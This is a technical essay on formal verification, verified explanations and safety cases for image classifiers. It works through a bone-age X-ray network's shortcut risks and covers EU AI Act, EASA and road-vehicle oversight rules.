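The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The properties for VGGNet-16 ranged from changes to a single pixel to changes across the whole image, and the tools had an average of 20 minutes for each. The transformers were about 2,000 times smaller, but their attention layers are harder to enclose between straight lines. In the transformer problems, every pixel could vary and the time limit was 100 seconds. The set also excluded problems that a basic method could prove. However, the transformers had only two or three layers, and each pixel could change by only one brightness level in 255.

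No tool proved any of the 45 properties of the traffic-sign classifiers. These properties allowed each pixel to change by between 1 and 15 units, and α,β-CROWN found a counterexample for 36 of them. The classifiers had most of their weights restricted to 1 or −1, and they were between 82% and 96% accurate on German signs.

#### The price of a provable network

Developers can train a network so that its bounds stay tight, but it then tends to be less accurate. Ladner and colleagues list six networks trained this way, and the next table shows four that classify CIFAR-10 photographs. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which there is a proof that no permitted change alters the class. The last column shows the share of properties on which α,β-CROWN timed out after 1,000 seconds.

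| Network | Permitted change per pixel | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | Out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard width | 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| Wide | 2/255 | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| Standard width | 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| Wide | 8/255 | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |

An ordinary network classifies about 95% of these photographs correctly. For the smaller change, the wide network has the lower certified accuracy, but this may be due more to the verifier than to the network. If all the unfinished proofs had succeeded, the wide network would have reached 74.6%, compared with 72.6% for the narrower one.

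#### Errors in the verifiers

Verification software can have bugs. In 2026, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one incorrect answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. Agate had 955 such cases, NeuralSAT had 94 and α,β-CROWN had one. Agate was an early version with a late bug in the code that outputs counterexamples.

A false proof may go unnoticed, whereas anyone can expose a false counterexample by running the network on it. On the vision transformers, a tool called Act reported proofs for all 200 properties, while α,β-CROWN reported 123. Act may have been better at this task, but the results don't establish this, because the designers of the problems had filtered out images with known counterexamples and warn that the set may not reveal unsound verifiers. No tool found a counterexample, so a program that always answered "proved" would also have received full marks. On two other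 sets of problems, Act received ten penalties for wrong answers.

Rounding is another source of error. Many verifiers reason about exact real numbers, while a deployed network rounds its results at every step, so a property that holds by a very small margin in theory could fail in practice. Ladner and colleagues describe a long-term goal of having tools output proofs that other software can check.

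### Explanations with a proof

Verifiers can also produce explanations. A verified explanation is a set of pixels that, if left unchanged, guarantees that the predicted class stays the same when each of the other pixels changes by up to ε. VeriX, which Wu, Wu and Barrett introduced in 2023, finds such sets for image classifiers.

*Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher et al., 2025) gives the basic procedure. It starts with every pixel fixed and releases them one at a time. After each release, a verifier checks whether the predicted class could now change. If it could, the procedure fixes that pixel again.

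Suppose a model answers "yes" when the score 3x₁ + x₂ − x₃ is above zero. At the input (1, 1, 1) the score is 3. Each released input may move by up to 1, to any value from 0 to 2.

| Inputs released | Lowest possible score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| x₃ | 3 + 1 − 2 = 2 | x₃ stays released |
| x₃ and x₂ | 3 + 0 − 2 = 1 | x₂ stays released |
| x₃, x₂ and x₁ | 0 + 0 − 2 = −2 | x₁ must stay fixed |

The verified explanation is x₁ alone. The other two inputs affect the score, but within these limits they cannot change the answer while x₁ stays at 1.

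#### How a verified explanation can leave out a shortcut

The result can depend on the order in which the procedure releases the inputs. Suppose x₁ stands for a hospital tag, x₂ stands for young bones, and the network predicts pre-puberty when x₁ + x₂ − 0.5 is above zero. Both inputs are 1, and each may move by up to 1. If the procedure tries the tag first, the lowest score is 0 + 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so it releases the tag. It can't then release the bones as well, because the score could fall to −0.5. The explanation therefore consists of the bones alone.

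This explanation is correct for this X-ray, but the network would also classify an adult's hand as pre-puberty if the tag were present, since 1 + 0 − 0.5 is above zero. Releasing the bones first would have given the tag as the explanation. An investigator who suspects shortcuts should therefore run the procedure in several orders and release suspect regions last, so that they are more likely to stay in the explanation.

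The size of ε also limits what a proof covers. Pasting a white tag onto a black margin changes some pixels by the full range of brightness, so a proof for changes of up to a tenth of that range does not cover the tag.

#### Making the search faster

The basic procedure needs one proof attempt per pixel, which means 784 attempts for a small picture of a digit and 50,176 for a 224-by-224-pixel image. At one minute per attempt, the larger image would take about 35 days.

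Bassan and colleagues reduce the work by merging units that behave alike. The smaller network outputs a range of scores that is guaranteed to contain the original network's scores, so any set of pixels that fixes its decision also fixes the original's. The explanation shrinks as the software enlarges the network in steps. They found most of each explanation with a small percentage of the original network. They report that explanations from faster methods without proofs usually failed to fix the decision.

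De Palma and colleagues deal with proof attempts that run out of time. When this happens, the basic procedure keeps the pixel in the explanation, although it may not matter. Their example is a small classifier trained on nine measurements from breast tumours. The basic procedure released six measurements and kept three, one because a counterexample existed and two because the verifier had run out of time.

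Their alternative labels such a measurement "unknown" and lets it vary in all later steps. In the same example, this method found five measurements that could not change the class, three with a counterexample, and one unknown. The explanation grew from three measurements to four, but it now separated the three that could change the class from the one the verifier could not resolve.

Earlier methods of this kind were mostly limited to networks with tens of units or to inputs with few dimensions. De Palma and colleagues applied theirs to a digit classifier with about 230,000 units. For one digit, with changes of up to 0.25 per pixel, the basic explanation covered too much of the image to be of much use. Their version marked a much smaller group of pixels with counterexamples, and these pointed to a recognisable change in the digit's shape.

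#### Proofs against one dangerous mistake

*Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (Wang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a stop sign that a network could mistake for a "no passing" sign or, more dangerously, for a 60 km/h limit. Ordinary verified explanations cover every other class at once, so the closest class tends to determine the result, even if that mistake would do little harm.

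With ViTaX, the user names the dangerous class. The software ranks the pixels by how strongly they affect a switch to that class, then looks for the longest run from the top of the ranking that can change by ε without the dangerous class overtaking the correct one. If the first 100 pixels can safely change, so can the first 50, which lets the software halve the search range at each step. An image with 784 pixels needs about 10 proof attempts instead of 784.

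ViTaX varies the marked pixels and keeps the others fixed, the reverse of a VeriX explanation. Wang and colleagues report that the explanations' faithfulness improved by more than 30% in tests on digits, letters, traffic signs and images for steering a taxiing aircraft.

Other researchers have added proofs to different kinds of explanation. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies the idea of a sufficient set to parts of the network itself, and *Verified SHAP* (2026) presents provable bounds on Shapley values. Such a proof removes sampling error, but even an exact Shapley value does not predict the effect of removing a tag.

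### Why "relies on the wheels, not the road" is hard to specify

Most of these proofs concern small changes to the pixels of one image. A hospital tag stays recognisable after such changes, so a verifier could prove that the bone-age network's prediction is stable even though the network relies on the tag.

To prove that a truck classifier relies on the wheels and not the road, someone has to give the verifier a precise definition of a wheel. No simple range of pixel values contains all the pictures with wheels and excludes those without, because wheels appear at any position, size and angle, in many colours, and are often partly hidden. The usual way to recognise wheels in photographs is to use another neural network.

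A hospital tag is easier because it lies in a known place. The reliance claim is a comparison between two runs of the same network, one with the tag and one without. The competition's original specification format could not express properties that involve the same network twice, but a new version released in 2026 can. Proving the claim for all hands still requires precisely describing the set of all hands.

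#### Describing images with a generator

One way to describe such a set is to place an image generator in front of the classifier and verify the two together. VNN-COMP includes a network that draws a vehicle on the road from five numbers, one for its distance and four for the surroundings. A second part of the network estimates the distance from the picture. Each property requires the estimate to stay close to the requested distance while all five numbers vary within small ranges. In 2026, α,β-CROWN proved 8 of the 21 properties and found counterexamples for 12.

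An investigator could build a similar generator for hospital tags, with inputs for position, size and brightness. The proof would then cover every tag the generator can draw, but not real tags that look different. Someone would therefore have to check the generator against real X-rays.

Another set of problems models a camera moving in a room. Its designers calculated the darkest and brightest values that each pixel takes during the movement, and the verifier considers every combination of values within these ranges. α,β-CROWN proved 93 of these 100 properties and found counterexamples for 6. But the movements were tiny, roughly 0.01 millimetres or 0.00025 degrees. Larger movements would widen the pixel ranges, which would then include many combinations that no camera could record.

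### Borrowing concepts from a vision-language model

Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues (2024), in *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models*, propose a language for writing specifications about concepts directly. Its basic statement compares the strength of two concepts in an image. For example, a developer can write

predict(truck) ⇒ wheels > ears

which means that whenever the model predicts "truck", the concept "wheels" must be stronger than the concept "ears". Developers can combine such statements with "and", "or" and "not".

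The strength of each concept comes from CLIP, which represents images and captions as lists of numbers that can be compared. Mangal and colleagues write several captions that mention wheels and average their representations to obtain a direction, c. They then need to compare this direction with the internal values z of the classifier under test, which uses different numbers. For this they fit a linear translation, Mz + d, that brings the classifier's values as close as possible to CLIP's on a set of training images. The strength of a concept is the cosine of the angle between the two:

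strength = cos(Mz + d, c)

This definition makes the proof much easier. Both cosines in a comparison contain the length of Mz + d, which cancels. The statement "wheels > ears" therefore becomes

(Mz + d) · (w − e) > 0

where w and e are the directions for wheels and ears, scaled to length 1. This is linear in z. If the classifier's last step is a single linear layer, "predicts truck" is also a set of linear conditions on z. The verifier then only has to find out whether any z in the permitted region satisfies the conditions for "truck" but violates the one for wheels, which standard software can do quickly. It doesn't have to pass bounds through the millions of operations between the pixels and z.

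Mangal and colleagues demonstrated the approach on a ResNet classifier for RIVAL10, a ten-class subset of ImageNet in which people have labelled attributes such as wheels.

#### What the proof assumes

The proof is exact, but it is about CLIP's directions and the fitted translation. Its meaning for real wheels depends on several assumptions.

The translation has to be accurate. Suppose z consists of two numbers between 0 and 1, the model predicts "truck" when z₁ is above 0.5, and the strength of wheels minus that of ears is z₁ − 0.4z₂. For every truck prediction this difference is above 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1, so the property is proved. If the translation can be off by 0.15, the true difference could be as low as −0.05, and the proof does not support the claim. The fitting procedure minimises the average error over training images, which does not limit the error for any single image.

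CLIP's representation of wheels also has to match what people mean by the word. SAIA, the automated agent that tested CLIP, found that CLIP associates teachers with classrooms. CLIP could associate wheels with roads in the same way, and a proof about "wheels" would then be partly about roads. Mangal and colleagues checked their concepts against human labels, but this is a statistical test, so the formal proof depends on an estimate. The assumption is even more doubtful for hand X-rays, since a general model may have been trained on few captions about growth plates.

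The verifier treats the part of the network that turns pixels into z as a black box, so its result also depends on the region of internal values it checks. The proof doesn't apply to real images that produce values outside that region, but if the region is too large, the verifier may report counterexamples that no image could produce.

Even if all these assumptions hold, the specification may not capture whether the classifier relies on a feature. Mangal and colleagues also allow the region to be a set of test images. A classifier that recognises trucks by the road could pass on such a set, because its internal values may encode wheels even if it doesn't use them to classify. A proof over a continuous region is stronger evidence, since it also covers combinations such as a strong road signal without wheels. But the property "wheels > ears" leaves out the road. A developer could write "wheels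 > road" instead, but that might fail on good photographs in which the road fills most of the picture.

### Verifying a whole system instead of the network

The final concern for a car or a drone is whether it stays safe, and some perception errors are harmless. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao et al., 2025) verifies the whole loop, in which a camera records an image, a network estimates the system's state from it, a controller chooses an action, and the action changes the state. The paper treats the camera and the network as a black box, so it needs no specification about pixels or concepts.

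The method has three steps.

1. **Build a model from data.** The researchers run the system, divide its possible states into cells, and count how often the network's estimate is right or wrong in each cell. They turn each count into an interval for the true probability.
2. **Compute the worst case.** Software called a probabilistic model checker finds the lowest probability of safe behaviour that is consistent with these intervals.
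3. **Check the model in a new environment.** The researchers collect new runs and calculate how probable it is that the new environment's error rates lie within the old intervals.

The resulting guarantee is that, with confidence 1 − γ, the system is safe in the new environment with probability at least 1 − β.

Suppose a car crashes only if its network misses an obstacle in two frames in a row, and the chance of a miss is estimated from data to be between 1% and 5% per frame. The highest crash probability is then 0.05², or 0.25%, so the car is safe with probability at least 99.75%. If tests in another city give a 90% probability that the miss rate there is also between 1% and 5%, the guarantee holds there with 90% confidence. If the miss rate in fog is 8%, confidence in the guarantee for fog should fall towards zero as data from fog accumulate. Widening the interval to 0–10% would include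 the fog rate but raise the highest crash probability to 1%.

Peper and colleagues tested the method on a simulated waypoint-following task and on the mountain car problem, a standard exercise in which a weak car must rock back and forth to climb a hill. A network estimated the car's position from pictures of the scene. The validation step reliably distinguished environments like the original from changed ones.

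The guarantee does not identify what the network relies on, so a shortcut that works in both environments counts as good perception.

Shortcuts could also undermine the calculation. The model draws the conditions for each moment independently, so missing an obstacle in one frame doesn't make missing it in the next more likely, except through changes in the car's state. But a network that detects pedestrians mainly near crosswalks might miss the same person in every frame. In the example, a 5% chance of missing an obstacle in every frame would mean a 5% chance of a crash, 20 times the calculated worst case.

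## Deciding how much a safety case can rest on inspection

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. For the bone-age network, a developer might submit heatmaps, a radiologist's approval of them, edit tests, the log of an automated search and some proofs. The hospital then has to decide which claims each item supports, and especially whether the radiologist's approval is good evidence that the network doesn't rely on a harmful shortcut.

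Papers such as *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* argue that trust should rest more on verification than on explanation. The evidence on inspectors suggests four premises for that view.

1. Inspectors usually recognise a cue as a fault only if they already suspect it, and no list of suspects is complete.
2. Even when an explanation shows the cue, inspectors often miss it or approve the model anyway.
3. A model has too many internal features and possible inputs for people to examine.
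4. Some models use signals that people cannot see or name.

If these premises hold, a safety case needs evidence that does not depend on a person noticing the fault.

### Testing the premises

Inspectors often miss cues they don't already suspect, but not always. Lapuschkin and colleagues did not suspect a copyright tag until a heatmap marked it. The premise is therefore right that inspectors can't guarantee they will find unknown cues, but it overstates how helpless they are. Software has the same limitation, since an agent may never test a hospital tag and a verifier checks only the property that someone gives it.

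Low detection rates are well documented, but mostly among lay people and among clinicians judging single predictions. A team of professional model auditors might do much better. Adding inspectors also helps if they know different things. If half of all inspectors find a hospital tag suspicious, a random panel of five includes at least one of them 97% of the time. But a larger panel doesn't help if nobody in the profession has learned to suspect tags.

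The number of features limits inspection more than the number of possible images does. A random sample of images can bound how often a known feature changes the prediction, however many images the operating domain contains. But a person would need 819 hours, or about 20 working weeks, to label the 49,152 entries of the autoencoder in *FailSAE* at one minute each, and those entries form 1.2 billion pairs. Software can test far more entries and pairs than a person can, but not every combination.

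The work on recorded race in X-rays supports the premise that models can use signals people cannot see. But an agent that has to describe each cue in words would probably miss such signals too. The premise is therefore a stronger reason to run experiments on recorded attributes, as those researchers did, than to prefer automated searches in general.

### What an inspector's approval is worth

Together, the premises show that inspection cannot establish the absence of a harmful shortcut. They do not show that inspection is worthless. Suppose, for illustration, that one in ten networks submitted for review is faulty, and that inspectors reject half of the faulty networks and a fifth of the sound ones. Among the networks they approve, the faulty share is

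(0.1 × 0.5) / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.8) ≈ 6.5%

Approval therefore lowers the probability of a fault from 10% to 6.5%. To lower it to 1%, the inspectors would have to detect about 93% of faults. To demonstrate that rate with 95% confidence, they would have to find about 40 planted faults without missing any.

If inspectors cannot see a fault, they will reject faulty and sound networks equally often, so their approval leaves the probability of that fault at 10%. A safety case should therefore give a separate detection rate for each kind of fault.

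### What inspection contributes

An unreliable inspector can still make a discovery that counts, because an edit test can confirm it however many other faults she has missed.

Inspection can also catch obvious faults before longer tests begin. If an attribution method that has passed its own tests highlights the image margin in most X-rays, the developer should investigate that before running a verifier for a week.

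Inspection is cheap, but it is no longer clearly cheaper than the alternatives. Inspecting 300 heatmaps would take about 3.3 hours at the speed of the participants in Kayser and colleagues' study, while ten rounds of the SAIA agent cost about $3. However, an inspector can work from real X-rays, while SAIA relies largely on generated images.

People also have to decide which features the network may rely on. Software can measure how much the network's estimate depends on signs of a patient's sex, but not whether that dependence is acceptable. A radiologist might accept it for most children, while a clinic that treats children with hormone disorders might object because the average difference between girls and boys is misleading for its patients.

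### Why automation alone is not enough

Automated checks need a specification, which people have to write. If its list of forbidden features leaves out the scanner's contrast setting, a verifier that works perfectly can still approve a network that relies on contrast. Automation therefore moves some human judgement from reading explanations to writing specifications. This helps because other experts can criticise a written specification before anyone runs a test, and software applies it to every image in the same way. But if none of those experts thinks of contrast, the specification will miss it, as an inspection would.

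An automated check may also share errors with the model it examines. Suppose a developer trains an image generator on the same tagged X-rays as the bone-age network. When an agent requests an image of a pre-puberty hand, the generator will tend to include the tag, making it hard for the agent to separate the tag's effect from that of the young bones. Proofs that use concepts from CLIP have a similar weakness if the classifier under test was built on CLIP.

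Multiplying the miss rates of two checks is misleading when the checks share errors. If an inspection and an automated search each miss 20% of faults, together they miss 4% when their errors are independent, but up to 20% when they overlook the same faults. An organisation can estimate the combined miss rate by running both on the same planted faults and counting those that neither finds. It can reduce the overlap by building the automated check from different training data and a different base model.

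None of these checks, human or automated, gives assurance against a supplier who means to hide a behaviour.

### A decision procedure for the bone-age network

Suppose three hospitals want the network to help radiologists estimate bone age in patients under nineteen. The limits and results in this example are illustrative, and the hospitals would have to set their own limits.

Before any testing, the developer and the hospitals write down the required and forbidden features, the limits, and the results that would stop deployment. Inspectors and an automated search then look for cues to add to the list. The edit tests go ahead even if they find none.

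| Evidence | Claim it supports | Result that stops deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy by hospital and age class | The network is accurate on images like these, for whatever reason | Accuracy below 85% in any group |
| Inspection of 300 heatmaps | The network has no obvious fault of a kind these inspectors caught in trials | A suspicious cue, until an edit test clears it |
| Automated search | The search found no reliance among the cues it tried | A cue that new images confirm and that exceeds its limit |
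| Edits to a listed feature in 6,000 X-rays | The feature changes fewer than one prediction in 1,000 | An upper bound above one in 1,000 |
| Swapping the hand but keeping the tag and background | The network responds to the hand | The prediction follows the new hand in under 90% of cases |
| Proof over the tag's corner | On each X-ray with a proof, nothing in that corner can change the class | A counterexample that a real tag could produce |

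The 6,000 X-rays come from different patients and allow for twenty forbidden features, each tested at 99.75% confidence. If editing the tag changes no predictions, the tag passes. If changing the contrast alters nine, the observed rate is 1.5 per thousand, and the network fails. If swapping the left-or-right marker alters two, the observed rate is only 0.33 per thousand, but the upper bound is about 1.7. That result is unresolved, so the hospitals should wait. To pass the marker, they would need about 10,100 X-rays with no more than two changes in total.

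If the developer retrains the network to fix the contrast problem, the earlier results no longer apply. The developer has to repeat all the edit tests, preferably on new X-rays, because removing one shortcut can expose another. The three hospitals each produce 400 hand X-rays a month, so collecting another 6,000 would take five months.

An unfinished proof doesn't stop deployment if the edit tests find no problems. A counterexample made of fine noise that doesn't resemble any tag doesn't stop it either, unless the hospitals are worried about deliberate attacks.

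#### Restricting the use

Some restrictions reduce the need to know what the network relies on. For example, software can remove most tags by blanking the margin around the hand before the network receives the X-ray. The developer must test the network again on blanked images, because the software may sometimes blank part of a finger as well.

The hospitals should also use the network only on the scanners in the test and only for clinical purposes. A court using it to decide a young migrant's legal age would be applying it to a different population, where an error has different consequences.

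#### Monitoring what remains

Features that nobody listed remain a risk after deployment. To watch for them, radiologists record their own estimate before seeing the network's, so that they cannot defer to it. They could do this for every patient in the first three months and for a random sample afterwards.

Suppose the radiologists and the network normally disagree on 8% of X-rays, or 32 of the 400 taken at one hospital each month. Chance makes this number vary with a standard deviation of about 5.4, so the hospital might set an alarm at 49. A new scanner that raises disagreement to 20% would almost certainly trigger it within a month.

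A shortcut that raises disagreement from 8% to 9% would be much harder to detect. The hospital would need about 6,600 X-rays, or more than sixteen months of data, for an even chance of a three-standard-deviation alarm. But if all the extra errors come from one portable scanner that takes 5% of the X-rays, disagreement for that scanner rises from 8% to 28%, and a separate alarm for it has about an even chance of sounding within a month. The hospitals should therefore monitor each scanner, tag style and age group separately, accept some false alarms, and suspend the network for the affected group until they can explain the change using edit tests.

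### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act applies its strictest duties to "high-risk" systems. It distinguishes the provider, which develops a system or has it developed and puts it on the market, from the deployer, which uses it. Its articles on transparency and human oversight treat explanations mainly as a way to help the deployer. *Article 13*, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires enough transparency for deployers "to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately".

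*Article 14*, as published by the European Commission, requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively while it is in use. The provider must enable them to understand the system's capacities and limitations, detect anomalies, stay aware of automation bias (relying too much on a machine's output), interpret the output correctly, override it, and stop the system. "Interpretation tools" appear only as an example of what helps people interpret the output. These requirements concern oversight of a system already in use, whereas an inspector of the bone-age network has to judge whether it should be used at all.

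Article 14 does not require a trial of whether overseers catch planted faults, and it sets no minimum detection rate. A regulator could argue that the word "effectively" implies some evidence that oversight works, but the article doesn't say what evidence. *Automation bias in the AI Act* says that the duty to make people aware of automation bias is hard to enforce, and argues that the Act's focus on providers neglects how a system's design and context of use cause that bias. The trials with clinicians suggest a further problem, since people can know about a danger and still defer to wrong advice.

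For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance, the article requires at least two competent people to separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. The second person helps only if the two don't make the same mistakes. The requirement has exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum where it is disproportionate under the law.

Evidence about the system itself comes under other articles. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) lists their subjects, including risk management, data governance, accuracy and robustness. Edit tests and proofs would fit more naturally under those articles than under human oversight.

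These duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which the European Parliament and Council adopted in July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. The bone-age network would probably fall under the later date, because AI-enabled medical devices remain within the high-risk rules, as the law firm Taylor Wessing explains in *Update AI enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*. If the developer sold the network before that date, the duties would generally apply only after a significant change to its design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even without such a change.

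Technical standards could eventually specify how to test oversight. A system that conforms to the EU's harmonised standards is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements. But only one such standard, covering providers' quality management, had appeared by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated that month. The others were still in development.

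### Aviation

The AI Act's transparency and oversight articles do not apply directly to aircraft. Under Articles 2 and 3 of Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the Commission must take the Act's high-risk requirements "into account" when it writes aviation rules, but aviation keeps its own approval procedures and authorities.

A 2024 concept paper from EASA, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, covers both uses of explanations. It places "development & post-ops" explainability, which serves engineers, certifiers and accident investigators, under AI assurance, and "operational" explainability, which serves users such as pilots and air traffic controllers, under human factors. The paper lists the limits of human comprehension and ensuring the absence of "unintended behaviour" among the challenges of machine learning. Its example applications include a camera system that guides landings and software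 that finds damage in X-ray images of aircraft parts. The paper is guidance for applicants and does not have the force of a regulation.

In November 2025 EASA published NPA 2025-07, a formal proposal on AI trustworthiness. In *Navigating the Runway*, a Halldale trade article, the agency describes operational explainability as a way to help operators understand a system's limitations and intervene safely. Developers would have to define the operating domain, show that their data represent it, and monitor the system in service. The proposal would also prohibit a certified system from learning during operation, so the network would stay as tested until a controlled update.

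The proposal is not yet law. A second proposal, which will apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation, was due in 2026, according to AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025). As of September 2026, EASA had not yet published it or responded to the comments on the first, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026).

EASA comes closer than the AI Act to addressing whether human oversight works. In a September conference paper, EASA (2026) wrote that simply placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, and suggested that authorities ask whether the expected human role is realistic in normal and abnormal operations. It did not ask for a measured detection rate.

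The paper is stricter about AI tools that approved organisations use. If people fully and independently verify a tool's output, the tool may not need qualification, meaning a formal demonstration that it is fit for its task. If a safety-related activity relies on the output without such verification, the tool should be qualified to a level that matches the risk. By this principle, an aircraft maker that cited an automated search as its only evidence against shortcuts would first have to show that the search finds them. The same reasoning would apply to human inspectors, but the paper does not extend it to them.

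*Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) notes that there are no regulatory guidelines on which tools and methods to use to meet EASA's objectives, such as defining a network's operating domain.

EASA's newest draft guidance, released in June 2026, also covers advanced automation whose human user may be absent during the operation (EASA, 2026). Explanations for an operator provide no protection if no operator is there to read them, so the safety case for such a system would have to rely on the developer's evidence and on monitoring.

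### Road vehicles

The Act's transparency and oversight articles also do not apply directly to road vehicles. Manufacturers can voluntarily adopt ISO/PAS 8800, a technical specification for AI safety in road vehicles. Pavlitska and colleagues describe it as the most comprehensive guidance on machine learning risks among the vehicle and AI standards they compare. They list its measures as redundancy, robustness testing and data augmentation (training on varied copies of the data). These change or test the system but do not measure how well a person detects faults from an explanation.

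Their account leaves the role of explanations in ISO/PAS 8800 unclear. They write that the specification addresses poor explainability, but their comparison table doesn't mark it as doing so. In their hazard analysis, they treat explanations as part of the developer's evidence. If engineers cannot validate or debug a network, its faults stay hidden until the car is on the road, where the driver is unaware of them. The corresponding safety goal is to monitor perception failures and trace their causes.
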